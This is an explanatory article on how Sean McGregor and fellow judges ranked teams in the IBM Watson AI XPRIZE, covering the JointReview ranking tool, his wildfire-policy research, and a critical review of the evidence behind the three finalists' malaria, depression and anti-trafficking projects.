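# Sean McGregor and the judging of the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE

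## The competition and McGregor's role in it

The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE (AI XPRIZE) was a $5 million contest for teams applying artificial intelligence to large social problems, among them malaria, depression and human trafficking. It was part of "AI for good", a movement to apply AI to social, health and environmental problems. The XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that designs and runs technology prizes, held the contest from 2016 to 2021 with IBM as sponsor. Each team chose its own problem and set its own goal, so the judges had to rank projects that shared little beyond their use of AI. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, was the contest's technical lead and wrote the main published accounts of how that ranking worked.

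### An open competition

Most prizes of this kind name a target in advance and pay whoever reaches it first. The XPRIZE Foundation became known for one such prize, the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first non-government organization to launch a reusable crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne, which Burt Rutan designed and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen financed, won it in October 2004. The judges mainly had to confirm that a craft had met the target, and did not have to weigh the importance of spaceflight against that of other goals, such as treating asthma.

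Each team in the AI XPRIZE was invited to create its own goal. Under the original guidelines (XPRIZE, 2016), the goal had to be an application of AI to a "grand challenge" with a novel outcome. The foundation called this an open competition. According to EE Times, it was the first of 14 XPRIZE contests since 1995 to let contestants choose the goal. Amir Banifatemi, who led the prize for the foundation, explained in Robotics Business Review's *Wild Card Entrants Join IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Competition* (2018) that hackathons and the challenges of US research agencies each focus on one domain, whereas this prize was meant to let the community identify the problems.

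The starting field that XPRIZE (2017) announced included teams working on the meaning of infants' cries, legal information for victims of domestic violence, a landfill that separates its own recyclables, and a monitor that uses the buzzing of honeybees to give advice on the hive's health. Letting teams choose their own problems was attractive because an organizer who fixes a target must already know which problem is worth solving and how to measure progress on it, and in 2016 it was far from clear where AI would prove useful.

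The drawback of an open competition is that the teams have no shared goal. A team could reach its own goal and still deserve to lose to a team with a harder or more important one. XPRIZE planned to judge teams against the standards in their own proposals and on the performance and scalability of their technology. The most weight would go to the potential for "exponential impact", the foundation's phrase for gains of ten times rather than ten percent. The judges were therefore comparing what teams might achieve as much as what they had achieved, especially in the early rounds.

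### From 147 teams to one winner

Banifatemi told EE Times that more than 9,000 initial inquiries had led to 870 submissions and then to 147 officially registered teams. XPRIZE said the teams came from 22 countries. Other accounts give the starting number as 148, and nobody seems to have explained the difference. XPRIZE's later history, *AI to solve global issues*, gives the number as "over 150", which may include teams that joined later.

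Under the original timetable, each team would submit a detailed development and testing plan by March 2017. Each year after that, the teams would submit progress reports and up to half of them would advance. The final would take place in 2020 on stage at TED, the conference series.

In December 2017, XPRIZE (2017) announced that 59 of the 147 teams, from 14 countries, had made the first cut. It also presented a top ten at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The judges ranked Amiko AI, a respiratory care company, first and Aifred Health, a Montreal team working on treatment for depression, second. In *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Names Top 2 Entries So Far* (Demaitre, 2017), Banifatemi cautioned that the ranking was a snapshot and could change. Amiko was not among the ten semifinalists two years later, and the eventual winner had not yet entered the competition when the ranking was announced.

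That winner entered the competition late. Because AI was moving quickly, the organizers opened two "wild card" rounds for new entrants, who had to show that their plans used radical advances unavailable at the start. Under the 2016 guidelines, few, if any, were expected to get in. XPRIZE reported that about 100 teams expressed interest in the first round, 16 applied, and the judges admitted three. OPTOSS AI, from the Netherlands, was working on disaster warnings. Mt. Cleverest, from the United States, proposed a free online textbook that improves itself. Zzapp Malaria, from Israel, planned to use satellite images to design anti-malaria campaigns for individual villages and towns.

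The three wild cards brought the field to 62. In November 2018 the judges cut it to 30, according to XPRIZE (2018), and the top ten competed in Montreal for milestone awards of $35,000, $20,000 and $5,000. A second wild-card round followed. By mid-2019, 34 teams in ten countries were active, working on 12 problem areas, XPRIZE wrote in an article for ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. If none of the 30 had dropped out, the second round must have added four.

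Judges reviewed those 34 teams in late 2019 and chose ten semifinalists, with the help of software that combined their scores into a proposed ranking. They had to compare very different projects. *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE announces 10 semifinalist teams* (The Robot Report, 2020) lists, among others, waste-sorting bins, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, biometric identification of children under five, and a scanning technology intended to spare billions of day-old male chicks from slaughter.

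In February 2020 the ten presented their work to the judges and a live audience at TED's headquarters in New York. Three became finalists: Aifred Health, Zzapp Malaria, and Marinus Analytics, a US company whose software helps police find victims of sex trafficking. The date of the announcement is uncertain. XPRIZE's history puts it in autumn 2020, while NoCamels (2021), an Israeli technology news site, reported it as that week's news in February 2021.

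The pandemic delayed the final, which had been due at TED in Vancouver in April 2020. It took place online in June 2021, in partnership with the magazine WIRED. Under the original plan, the live and online audience would have voted to decide the final order. Banifatemi had defended this in 2017 on the ground that the public cannot evaluate technology but can have an opinion about its impact. Instead, XPRIZE convened a global jury to pick the winner, and the public voted only on a separate title, "Most Inspiring Team". Zzapp Malaria won both the competition and the public vote.

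Zzapp received $3 million, Aifred Health $1 million and Marinus Analytics $500,000. XPRIZE had earmarked the remaining $500,000 of the $5 million purse for milestone prizes.

### Who did what

Several groups shared the work, and one group's decisions are easily credited to another. Banifatemi was prize lead and the contest's public spokesperson in its first years, and others at XPRIZE took on prominent roles later. RTInsights' *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Enters Final Stage of Competition* (2020) names Devin Krotman as director of the prize. Neama Dadkhahnikoo, the foundation's director of AI and data operations, explained the judging in WIRED Brand Lab's *Inside the $5 Million Competition Defining the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a promotional piece produced for XPRIZE in 2021.

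The judges, not the foundation, awarded points and decided which teams advanced. An advisory board, whose members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Peter Norvig and Manuela Veloso, chose the judges and helped shape the criteria. Banifatemi described the judges as independent of IBM, the sponsor, and nothing suggests otherwise, though two board members, Francesca Rossi and Rob High, worked for the company. By May 2018 there were 33 judges, with about 50 other experts to call on. In the first round, three or four judges looked at each team.

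*Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (McGregor, 2022) describes another group, the "red judges", who both mentored teams and represented the interests of society in the reviews that informed the presiding judges.

McGregor's exact role is less clear. XPRIZE's biography, *Sean McGregor*, calls him "a technical lead" for the prize, so there may have been others. In a 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, he gave his title as "technical lead consultant". The prize was not his only job. The biography also lists him as a member of technical staff at Syntiant, a chip company, where he developed neural networks to run on analog processors at very low power.

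By his own account, McGregor came to the work by accident. Shortly before defending his doctorate at Oregon State University, he signed a lease in Orange County, California, for an internship, and learned on his first morning that the company had cut the position. He turned to teaching and consulting to pay the rent, and the AI XPRIZE was his first major engagement. He defended in 2017, and according to the interview he lost the internship in a January. If it was January 2017, the competition's open format had already been published before he joined.

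Public sources give little detail about McGregor's daily duties as technical lead. In December 2017 he presented the milestone awards session at NIPS with Banifatemi and Rania Khalaf (Banifatemi, Khalaf and McGregor, 2017, *AI XPRIZE Milestone award*). He and Banifatemi wrote two accounts of the competition's first year, both from 2018. He later published a description of JointReview, the visual tool judges used to negotiate a combined ranking, and thanked "many XPRIZE staff members and consultants" for supporting its development and use. McGregor could fairly be called the main chronicler of the judging and one of the people who built its tools. No source credits him with the idea of an open competition, the choice of judges or the selection of Zzapp Malaria.

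### Wildfires and conflicting values

Before the prize, McGregor had worked on a related problem. In his doctoral research, he studied whether forest managers should put out fires started by lightning or let them burn. Putting a fire out costs money and lets fuel build up for later, larger fires, while letting it burn fills the air with smoke. Timber companies, homeowners and wildlife biologists weigh these effects differently, and their disputes occasionally turned violent in the Pacific Northwest of the 1990s.

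McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, modelled part of the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a situation in which someone acts, collects a reward, and finds the world in a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Every lightning fire was a decision point with two options, suppress or let burn, and the simulation ran for a hundred years. The value of a policy was its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

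V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here each r is the reward that follows one decision, and γ is a discount factor. An optimization program called SMAC then searched for the policy with the highest V. Simulating one century could take up to seven hours, so the search used a faster approximation of the simulator.

The political choices are all in r, which the researchers built from five parts: firefighting costs, timber harvest, closeness to an ecological restoration target, smoky days, and the kind of forest that hikers and campers prefer. They combined these parts in four ways to represent different constituencies. With home owners' values, which covered only air quality and recreation, the best policy suppressed about 80% of fires. With timber companies' values, the best policy let most fires burn because this increased harvests. A "politics" constituency, representing a decision-maker who does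 not pay for firefighting, also favoured letting most fires burn, but for ecological reasons. An unweighted sum of all the costs and revenues led to much the same policy.

McGregor and colleagues checked these policies by running each at least 50 times on the full simulator. The fast approximation had overestimated the policies' value, though not wildly, and only the home-owner policy was clearly better than every alternative. So the study is better evidence that the recommendation depends on the values used than that any one policy is best for timber companies.

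By his own account, McGregor drew two lessons from his doctoral project. The first was that there was no single right answer to a fire, so he ended up building an interface in which users could change the values, for instance by setting the weight on smoke to zero, and see the policy change. The second was to be wary of handing such a tool over. People who heard about the research would describe plans for using it that missed the point, and he did not want to learn that a land manager had followed his "wildfire assistant" and been left with a charred landscape.

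In 2022 McGregor presented the wildfire interface and JointReview together as examples of tools that let people with competing interests see the trade-offs and negotiate over them. He drew this connection in hindsight, and there is no evidence that XPRIZE hired him because of the forest work. The prize was also harder in one way, because its judges had no common model of malaria, depression and sex trafficking, and no shared unit for measuring the results. Home owners and timber companies disagreed about what a forest is for, but they could at least use the same simulator to predict what would happen to it.

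## How judges compared teams with different goals

The AI XPRIZE judges had no common unit for measuring teams, so they worked from written reports and a shared list of criteria. By 2019 they were comparing teams with one another in small batches. Software combined those comparisons into a proposed ranking of all the teams, and judges then decided which ones to advance. XPRIZE revised the rules every year, so the procedure used in one round may not apply to the next.

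### What the teams submitted

Each team's development and testing plan set out its goal and the standards it expected to meet. XPRIZE wanted the first progress report, due in September 2017, to give specific evidence that the team was on course for the goal it had chosen. Later reports were due in September 2018 and October 2019. Entries had to rely substantially on an innovative use of AI, but XPRIZE told teams that using IBM's Watson tools would not affect their scores.

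Judges could compare what each team achieved with what it had planned, but a cautious team could do well on that measure by promising little. So the judges also needed criteria that applied to every team, whatever its goal.

### From seven criteria to four

The 2016 XPRIZE guidelines listed seven criteria. By the end of the contest, XPRIZE was using four: technical achievement, evidence of real-world impact, how far that impact could scale, and ethics and safety. The guidelines do not link the two lists, so the last column below is only a rough match.

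| 2016 criterion | What a team had to show | Nearest final criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency | A technically mature and effective solution | Achieved technical impact |
| Novelty in problem | Technology that is new to the chosen problem area | Achieved technical impact |
| Efficacy | A solution robust to the real world, with enough evidence to evaluate it fully | Evidenced real-world impact |
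| Practicality | Evidence that the practical conditions for real-world impact are in place | Evidenced real-world impact |
| Impact within problem area | High confidence that the technology will likely have significant impact at scale | Scalability of real-world impact |
| Problem significance | A very large challenge with global impact | None |
| Ethics | An adequate ethical evaluation, with negative outcomes and biases addressed | Ethics and safety |

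Under the early list, teams already had to provide evidence for efficacy and practicality. But they also earned credit for the size of the problem they had picked and the impact they expected to have later, and in 2017 potential carried the most weight. The final list has no separate criterion for the size of the problem. The promotional article *Inside the $5 Million Competition Defining the Future of Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes the words "achieved" and "evidenced" and adds that the foundation does not deal in hypotheticals.

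Scalability is largely a forecast, because a team that works in six districts can only argue that its method would work in six hundred. Ambition is worth rewarding but isn't evidence of benefit, and the XPRIZE question-and-answer page that lists the four criteria also says the grand prize will go to the most ambitious and audacious team.

Still, a shift from promise towards evidence suits a contest that lasts for years. In 2017 few teams could have had results, and demanding them would have favoured companies that already had a product. By late 2019 the original teams had been at work for more than two years, so judges had less reason to credit promise alone. The drawback is that evidence takes longer to gather in some fields than in others. A team that sorts waste can count correctly sorted items within a week, while a team that treats depression has to wait much longer to learn whether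 patients improve.

It is not clear when the seven criteria became four. The Robot Report lists the categories for the late-2019 review as technical performance, real-world impact, future impact and ethics, which is close to the final list.

Ethics appears in both lists, and the 2016 version asked each team to evaluate its own technology. In the Digital Safety Research Institute's summary of his 2023 *IEEE Computer* article, *A Scaled Multiyear Responsible AI Impact Assessment*, McGregor describes identifying risks as the key to the AI XPRIZE process and refers to the self-examination that the prize required. Because a team may overlook its own faults or prefer not to mention them, someone outside the team also has to look for them.

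### Judges and red judges

The advisory board chose judges over about a year, as it learned what the teams were working on. Banifatemi told Demaitre that the contest needed people who understood the frontiers of AI and people with experience in fields such as psychology, education or climatology. First-round judges also checked that a proposal was novel and neither too early nor too late. McGregor names 37 judges who served at some point in the four years. Each judge assessed only a few teams per round, so none could have ranked the whole field.

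The red judges were a separate group who mentored teams and spoke for society in the reviews. McGregor names more than 30 of them. He does not explain their title, but it recalls the "red team", a group that attacks a plan to find its weaknesses. *Nicola is a red judge for the AI XPRIZE* (2019), a short notice from Royal Holloway, a University of London college, is evidently about Nicola Paoletti, whom McGregor lists as assigned to mentor a team using genetic algorithms for type 1 diabetes.

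The roles of mentor and reviewer conflict. A mentor learns things that may never reach a written report, such as which result the team could not repeat, and so is well placed to speak up for the public. But mentors also grow attached to their teams and may end up assessing their own advice. The team also has a reason to be guarded, since admitting a problem could help the mentor advise them but count against them in the review.

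McGregor calls the double task challenging but does not say how the red judges managed it or how they were supposed to determine society's interests. The main safeguard seems to have been that red judges informed the decision but presiding judges made it. This limits the damage a biased mentor can do, though the mentor's information would still be biased.

### Why the judges ranked teams

If each judge reviews only a few teams, someone has to combine the judgments. The simplest method is to average the judges' scores. This works badly when one judge would give a 4 to work that another would give a 3, because a team's place then depends on which judges it got.

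McGregor took his alternative from *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017), a study of how a large machine learning conference chose among 2,425 papers. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. The organizers had defined the scores (a 3, for instance, meant the top 30% of submissions), but the study found that reviewers' scores deviated significantly from these definitions.

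Ties were another problem. On each of the four features, a reviewer who had read two papers gave both the same score more than 30% of the time. Ties were even more common among the accepted papers and the best of the rejected ones, which is where a conference most needs to tell papers apart.

After the reviews were in, the organizers asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read, and 2,189 reviewers did. Such a ranking has no ties and doesn't depend on what each reviewer means by a score of 4. Shah and colleagues recommended that future conferences collect both scores on separate features and an overall ranking. Having both also exposes mistakes, such as those of 44 reviewers who ranked one paper below another that they had scored lower on all four features.

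Reviewers in the study agreed about as often in their rankings as in their scores. The conference did not use the rankings in its decisions, and there was no true order of the papers to check them against, so the study could not show that rankings lead to better choices. It also left open how to design an algorithm that combines scores and rankings. McGregor and the XPRIZE staff were therefore building on a plausible recommendation and applying it to entries that had far less in common than papers at one conference.

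### How JointReview worked

McGregor describes JointReview, the judges' tool for negotiating a combined ranking, through an example with 27 submissions and more than 30 reviewing judges.

Each judge first ranked a few entries, without ties. These rankings went into what McGregor calls a sparse tensor. A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions, and this one was sparse, or mostly empty, because each judge read only a handful of entries. His caption mentions attributes that reviewers ranked, so the judges probably ranked entries separately on several criteria.

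An algorithm then searched for the order of all the entries that best fitted the judges' rankings. It minimized a penalty that rises when the order contradicts a judge, for example by placing the waste bin above the honeybee monitor when the judge ranked them the other way round.

Finally, a small panel of judges reviewed the result. Their screen showed the proposed order as the rows of a matrix, with the costs beside it. When the panel dragged a team up or down, the software recalculated the costs, showing how far the move went against the rankings of absent judges. The panel could still make the move. It advanced most of the teams the algorithm had selected, but not all.

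McGregor does not date the example or say how many teams the panel swapped or why. The example closely resembles the late-2019 review, in which judges also saw the algorithm's ranking in an interactive display, according to The Robot Report. But that review covered 34 teams. If McGregor is describing the same review, his example leaves out seven teams, perhaps because they never submitted a report.

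### A toy example

McGregor's paper does not give the formula for the cost. The simplest candidate is a count of violated pairs:

cost(order) = number of times a judge put X above Y and the order puts Y above X

This example applies the count to invented judges and teams. Judge 1 ranks A above B above C. Judge 2 ranks B above C above D. Judge 3 ranks D above A above B. Each ranking contains three pairs, so there are nine judgments. Judges 1 and 3 both put A above B, and judges 1 and 2 both put B above C, so any order that doesn't keep A above B above C contradicts at least three of the nine judgments. The remaining choice is where to put D.

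| Order | Judgments it violates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D-A-B-C | Judge 2: B above D, C above D | 2 |
| A-D-B-C | Judge 3: D above A. Judge 2: B above D, C above D | 3 |
| A-B-D-C | Judge 3: D above A, D above B. Judge 2: C above D | 3 |
| A-B-C-D | Judge 3: D above A, D above B | 2 |

The two orders with the lowest count tie at two, and one has D first while the other has D last. The count doesn't show which is right. It also rules out the compromise most people would choose, because putting D in the middle gives a higher count than putting it first or last.

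Averaging the positions that the judges assigned gives a different ranking, with A first (1.5), B and D tied for second (2), and C last (2.5). D is now in the middle, which the count of violations rules out. Whoever writes the software therefore makes a judgment about the teams by choosing the formula. A fourth judge who compared A with D directly would break the tie in the count, but one person's opinion would then decide whether D came first or last.

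Sparse rankings also need to overlap so that they can be combined. Shah and colleagues checked whether their conference had groups of reviewers or papers with little connection to the rest, because the rankings would give little basis for comparing papers across such groups. This risk is greater in an open competition. If doctors had read only the health teams and teachers only the education teams, the table would have contained no comparison between the two fields, and every way of interleaving them would have fit the rankings equally well. To connect the fields, some judges had to rank teams outside their specialty, where they were presumably less confident.

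### Bias and honest disagreement

In *Inside the $5 Million Competition Defining the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Dadkhahnikoo says that XPRIZE also ran Monte Carlo simulations to see how judges' biases would affect the rankings. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with random inputs to see how much the result varies. The article's example of a bias is a judge with a medical degree who leans toward health projects. XPRIZE wanted to develop a method for finding a true and ideally unbiased ranking.

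Dadkhahnikoo does not describe the set-up or give any results. Normally, one would invent a correct order, simulate judges who each see a few teams and favour certain fields, and check how closely a method recovers the order from their rankings. This is a sensible test to run before a review. It can show that a method copes with a certain amount of bias, and perhaps how many judges each team needs, but not how biased the real judges were.

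It also assumes that there is a correct order to recover. Suppose judge 3 in the toy example is a doctor and D is a health project. The doctor may have put D first out of fondness for medicine, in which case the ranking contains an error that a good method should reduce. Or the doctor may believe, after careful thought, that preventing deaths matters more than anything the other teams offer. Reducing the influence of that belief would mean taking a side on a question of values, and the rankings alone don't show which case applies.

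McGregor seems to lean toward the second reading. He writes that ranking projects by the good they have achieved leads to philosophical disagreements, which people have to negotiate. He had drawn the same lesson from the wildfire research. On that view, it makes sense for JointReview to end with a conversation, because a panel, unlike an algorithm, can ask the doctor for reasons.

### Who had the last word

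The later stages relied less on software, as far as anyone has reported. *A More Hopeful Vision*, the web page for the final, lists six semifinal judges, including a cardiologist, a philosopher and the head of a technology programme at a consortium of aid organizations. Its summary for each finalist explains why the problem matters, then gives an advocate's case for placing the team first and a critic's case against. Unlike a ranking, this format shows the strongest objection to each team. Dadkhahnikoo said that choosing among the last three was like comparing apples and oranges and that all of them should win. XPRIZE left that choice to the global jury.

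One objection to tools like JointReview is that they help people negotiate but leave open who gets to take part and who decides. McGregor accepts that they do not settle who holds the power, and he expects them to be controversial where the people affected stand to gain or lose very different things. He replies that the existing way of making decisions will persist without them, and that they at least make it possible to accommodate everyone's interests more directly.

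The reply is partly fair. JointReview showed the panel how far it was departing from the views of more than 30 other judges before it could overrule them. Without it, a small panel might have picked the teams with only a vague sense of those views. But only judges took part, chosen by the advisory board and working under XPRIZE's rules. McGregor's account doesn't mention any ranking by the people the projects aimed to help, such as villagers in malarial regions or patients with depression. The red judges spoke on their behalf, and the panel was free to disagree.

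## What the judging showed about real-world impact

McGregor describes the AI XPRIZE as rewarding the teams that made the greatest advances "for good". How well the judges could identify those teams depended on their evidence, which was thin at first and still had large gaps at the end.

In their 2018 accounts of the first year, McGregor and Banifatemi compared the kinds of problems that advanced with those the judges rejected. The entries ranged from health care, education and sustainability to robotics and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). McGregor and Banifatemi encouraged researchers to work on problems that are important for humanity, technically challenging and solvable before the competition ended.

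These conditions conflict, since many important problems remain unsolved because solving them takes more than four years. "Feasible" is also ambiguous, because a team may have time to build a working product but not to find out whether it helps anyone. This ambiguity mattered little in the first round, when judges were mostly reading plans. Banifatemi told The Robot Report that each application needed, among other things, "a prediction of its impact on society". The first cut, which left 59 teams, therefore shows which problems looked promising to experts in 2017, but not where AI had done any good.

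More evidence was available by the semifinal. XPRIZE published the judges' advocate-and-critic summaries of the three finalists on a promotional page that also advertises IBM's Watson products. The equally promotional companion article, *Inside the $5 Million Competition Defining the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credits the prize with helping to make AI "an indispensable friend to humanity". The criticisms in this material deserve more trust than the praise, since neither XPRIZE nor IBM had an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

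### Zzapp Malaria

Zzapp helps governments and aid groups with larviciding, which means applying a substance that kills mosquito larvae to the puddles, ditches and swamps where mosquitoes breed. Its software finds houses on satellite images, marks out the area to search and guides field workers by phone to each body of water.

The advocate argued that Zzapp had pilots in six African countries, covering more than 500,000 people, and that its app made field work thorough and efficient. The critic objected that nobody had yet validated the team's mosquito simulator, that the team had not shown that the system's five separate components worked together, and that the system was not ready for operational use.

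The figure of 500,000 is the number of people living where someone had used the system. They benefit only if workers find most of the water and treat it on time, mosquitoes become scarcer, and fewer people then catch malaria. A pilot in the Ghanaian mining town of Obuasi showed that success at an early step doesn't guarantee success at the last.

*Harnessing digital tools for the management of large-scale larviciding operations* (Williams, Desewu and colleagues, 2024) describes two tests in Obuasi. In 2018, the researchers randomly split ten field workers into two teams, which searched the same two areas on alternate days. The team with the app found 82 valid water bodies, 28% more than the other team's 64. But the same five people had the app on both days, so they may have been better searchers.

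The second test ran from August 2020 to March 2021, during the last stage of the prize. Workers found 4,063 water bodies in an area with about 208,000 residents and treated each about six times. The typical mosquito trap in the treated area then caught 38% fewer malaria-carrying mosquitoes than before, while the typical trap in an untreated area caught 65% more. Relative to the untreated area, this is the reported 62% reduction (0.62 ÷ 1.65 = 0.38), but malaria cases did not fall.

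Williams and colleagues suggest that treating water every two weeks was not often enough, and that a general rise in malaria in Obuasi may have masked an effect. They also report that cases were down 40% relative to the control area a month after treatment stopped, though a single month is weak evidence. Another possible reason is that while catches of one malaria-carrying mosquito, *Anopheles gambiae*, fell by 86%, catches of another, *Anopheles funestus*, more than tripled. *Funestus* probably breeds in marshes at the edge of town, and workers had covered 83% of the densely built areas but only 18% of the uninhabited land around them. The control area was also a poor comparison, because it was more rural and had hardly any *funestus*.

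A later campaign in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island country off the west coast of central Africa, had a more encouraging result. Zzapp and the health ministry treated three of the country's seven districts, home to 73% of its people, for $0.86 per person. Vigodny, Ben Aharon and colleagues (2023), in *Digitally managed larviciding as a cost-effective intervention for urban malaria*, report that malaria incidence fell by 52.5%. That figure is easy to misread, because malaria rose in both the treated and the untreated districts.

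| Districts | Weekly cases per 10,000 people, before | After | After ÷ before | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2.83 | 4.82 | 1.70 | 1.99 |
| Untreated | 0.86 | 3.08 | 3.57 | 2.22 |

The reduction is 1 − 1.70/3.57, or about 52.5%. This calculation assumes that, without treatment, malaria would have multiplied by the same factor in both places. If it had risen by the same amount in both, the treated districts would have reached 5.05 cases without treatment, and the reduction would be about 5%. The first assumption is more natural for an infectious disease, since more cases lead to more infections. But the untreated districts started with less than a third as much malaria as the treated ones, and a few outbreaks can quickly multiply a low rate.

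The strength of the statistical evidence also depends on whether villages or districts are compared. Comparing villages gives a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But mosquitoes fly between villages, so neighbouring villages are not independent tests. Comparing districts gives a p-value of 0.35, which is weak evidence, but there were only three districts on each side. There are only 20 ways to assign six districts to two groups of three, so even a perfect result would arise by chance one time in 20.

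Vigodny and colleagues call for a larger randomized trial that would also compare the digital method with conventional larviciding. Nobody seems to have published one. In June 2026 Ghana began a pilot that combines Zzapp's platform with drones that map and spray breeding sites. The pilot will study feasibility, efficiency and operational requirements, according to MESA's *Harnessing drones and AI to combat malaria in Ghana* (2026), so it may not establish the effect on malaria either.

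These studies only partly address the criticism. Zzapp has shown that governments and companies can run large campaigns with its system, and an effect on malaria is plausible. The São Tomé study did not assess the AI that plans combinations of anti-malaria measures, and neither study validates the simulator. XPRIZE's *Deep Tech + Exploration* presents the winner as a team that uses AI to pinpoint malaria hotspots and optimize strategies, but much of the published evidence is about supervising the people who look for puddles. In São Tomé, for example, managers could trace 64% of the failed treatments to 15% of the workers, whom they then retrained or moved. Such supervision may well be the software's most valuable use, though most people wouldn't expect it from XPRIZE's description.

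### Aifred Health

Aifred's software helps doctors choose a treatment for depression. Finding one that works often takes several attempts. The advocate cited strong evidence that Aifred's model chose effective treatments significantly better than chance. The critic pointed out that chance was the wrong comparison, because doctors don't choose drugs at random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients recover on a randomly chosen drug, 35% on the model's choice and 36% on their doctor's. The model beats chance, but patients would do slightly better with their doctor's choice. Aifred had designed and funded a 350-patient trial to compare its tool with real clinical care, but the trial had not begun by the time of the final.

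In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) report a trial that randomly assigned 47 clinicians in Canada and the United States to two groups. Both groups received training in treatment guidelines and saw their patients' questionnaire results. One group also had Aifred's tool, which combines a rule-based version of the guidelines with an AI model. The model was trained on data from 9,042 patients in earlier studies and estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. Clinicians could ignore the tool.

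The main outcome was remission, defined as a score below 11 on a standard depression scale. Twelve of the 42 patients in the Aifred group (28.6%) reached it, compared with none of the 19 in the control group (p = 0.01). The raters did not know which group each patient was in. The study was a much better test than the one the judges had seen, because the control patients received good ordinary care.

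The trial was also far smaller than planned, because pandemic delays used up its money and it stopped early, in November 2023. Much of the result depends on the fact that none of the 19 control patients recovered. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of such patients to recover, or roughly two people. At that rate, a group of 19 would have no recoveries about one time in seven. If two had recovered, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19, which is too high to be convincing. The test also treats patients as independent, although the trial assigned clinicians rather than individual patients to groups, and some patients shared a clinician.

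Clinicians with the tool enrolled 53 patients, while the others enrolled only 21. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that the first group may have been more motivated, and motivated doctors may give better care. Twelve of the paper's authors, including Benrimoh, were employees or shareholders of Aifred, and the team calls for independent replication.

Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from the AI. About two-thirds of the clinicians in the Aifred group looked at the model's predictions at the first visit, and almost none did later, as the designers intended. The clinicians kept using the guideline module, and 74% opened it at the third visit. The model also tended to rank the same drug, escitalopram, first. Any improvement in remission could therefore have come mainly from reminding doctors to follow the guidelines. That would still help patients, but it would be weak evidence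 that a neural network can match people to drugs.

A larger trial of a different tool gives some sense of what to expect. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) describes a study of PETRUSHKA, a machine learning program that suggests three antidepressants for each patient. The study followed 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. After eight weeks, 17% of those whose treatment the tool guided had stopped their medication, compared with 27% under usual care. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group also reported milder symptoms at 24 weeks, but they knew how their drug had been chosen. Assessors who did not know found no significant difference. The tool worked less well in Canada, where the study took place in a psychiatric setting. Aifred's patients all came from psychiatric practices too, which is another reason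 to be wary of a gap as wide as 28.6% to zero.

So the trial improved Aifred's evidence without settling the matter. Every site was in North America, so the trial also did not address the critic's other main worry, that depression appears differently across cultures and that use outside North America would need more data or testing.

### Marinus Analytics

Marinus had the longest record of use. Its main product, Traffic Jam, uses facial recognition and language analysis to help police find victims of sex trafficking. The advocate noted that the company had been operating since 2014, had verifiably supported successful investigations, and had paying customers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. About 171 people used its products each week.

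Paying customers are better evidence than a plan or a demonstration, since police departments presumably wouldn't keep paying for software that never helped. But the departments can only vouch that the software is useful to them. The critic noted that police work with sensitive information, so the judges were left with anecdotes and couldn't assess the company's claims beyond specific cases.

A successful case shows that the software can help. Estimating how much it helps also requires knowing how many searches didn't help, how often police would have found the victim anyway, and how often a false match drew an innocent person into an investigation. A company has good reason to keep track of its successes, but people whom the software wrongly identified may never find out.

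That last group matters because of the critic's other objection. Marinus's database included many people not engaged in sex trafficking, so its facial recognition raised serious risks to privacy and autonomy. These people bear the risk, but they are not customers and most do not benefit. The advocate saw the company's recent expansion into child protective services and large-scale fraud as a strength. For someone worried about privacy, the same expansion means more searches, for more purposes, and new ways for a mistake to do harm. More anecdotes about rescued victims could not resolve this disagreement, because it is partly about how much intrusion a rescue justifies.

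### McGregor's case for self-examination

In his 2023 *IEEE Computer* article, McGregor, by then director of advanced test research at the Digital Safety Research Institute, concluded from the prize that any responsible AI engineering process should identify risks "so that they can be appropriately regulated". He recommended that governments create a business environment that forces companies to examine themselves as the prize required. The article's title calls the contest an impact assessment, meaning a structured examination of the benefits and harms an AI system may bring.

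The finalists' summaries give this argument some support by identifying specific problems that a regulator or buyer could act on. The critics' judgment has also held up well. Years later, the studies of Zzapp and Aifred still leave unresolved much of what the critics questioned.

However, reviewers from outside the teams made these criticisms. The summaries don't show whether Marinus itself had raised the privacy problem, or whether Aifred had volunteered that random assignment was a weak comparison. They are better evidence for outside review than for self-examination, so a law that copied only the teams' self-examination might leave out the more useful part of the process.

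Companies under a legal duty would also behave differently from contestants. The AI XPRIZE teams volunteered because they wanted money and recognition, and a team with something serious to hide could stay away. A law would also cover companies that would have stayed away. Those companies would have more reason than contestants to hide risks, since admitting one might delay a product or invite a lawsuit. But a government can demand records and punish false statements, which a prize organizer can hardly do. McGregor may be right that compulsion would work, but a contest among volunteers can't show that.

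Much of the evidence also came from the teams, and the judges had limited means of checking it. After the prize, company staff still helped write up both the Zzapp studies and the Aifred trial. This is common in early research and doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the studies.

Ranking teams is also a different task from regulating products. One team has to come first, even if none is ready for use. Zzapp won after a critic had said that its system was not ready. Both judgments could be right, because the jury only had to prefer Zzapp to two other teams. A regulator has to decide whether a product is safe enough, and must be able to refuse all three.

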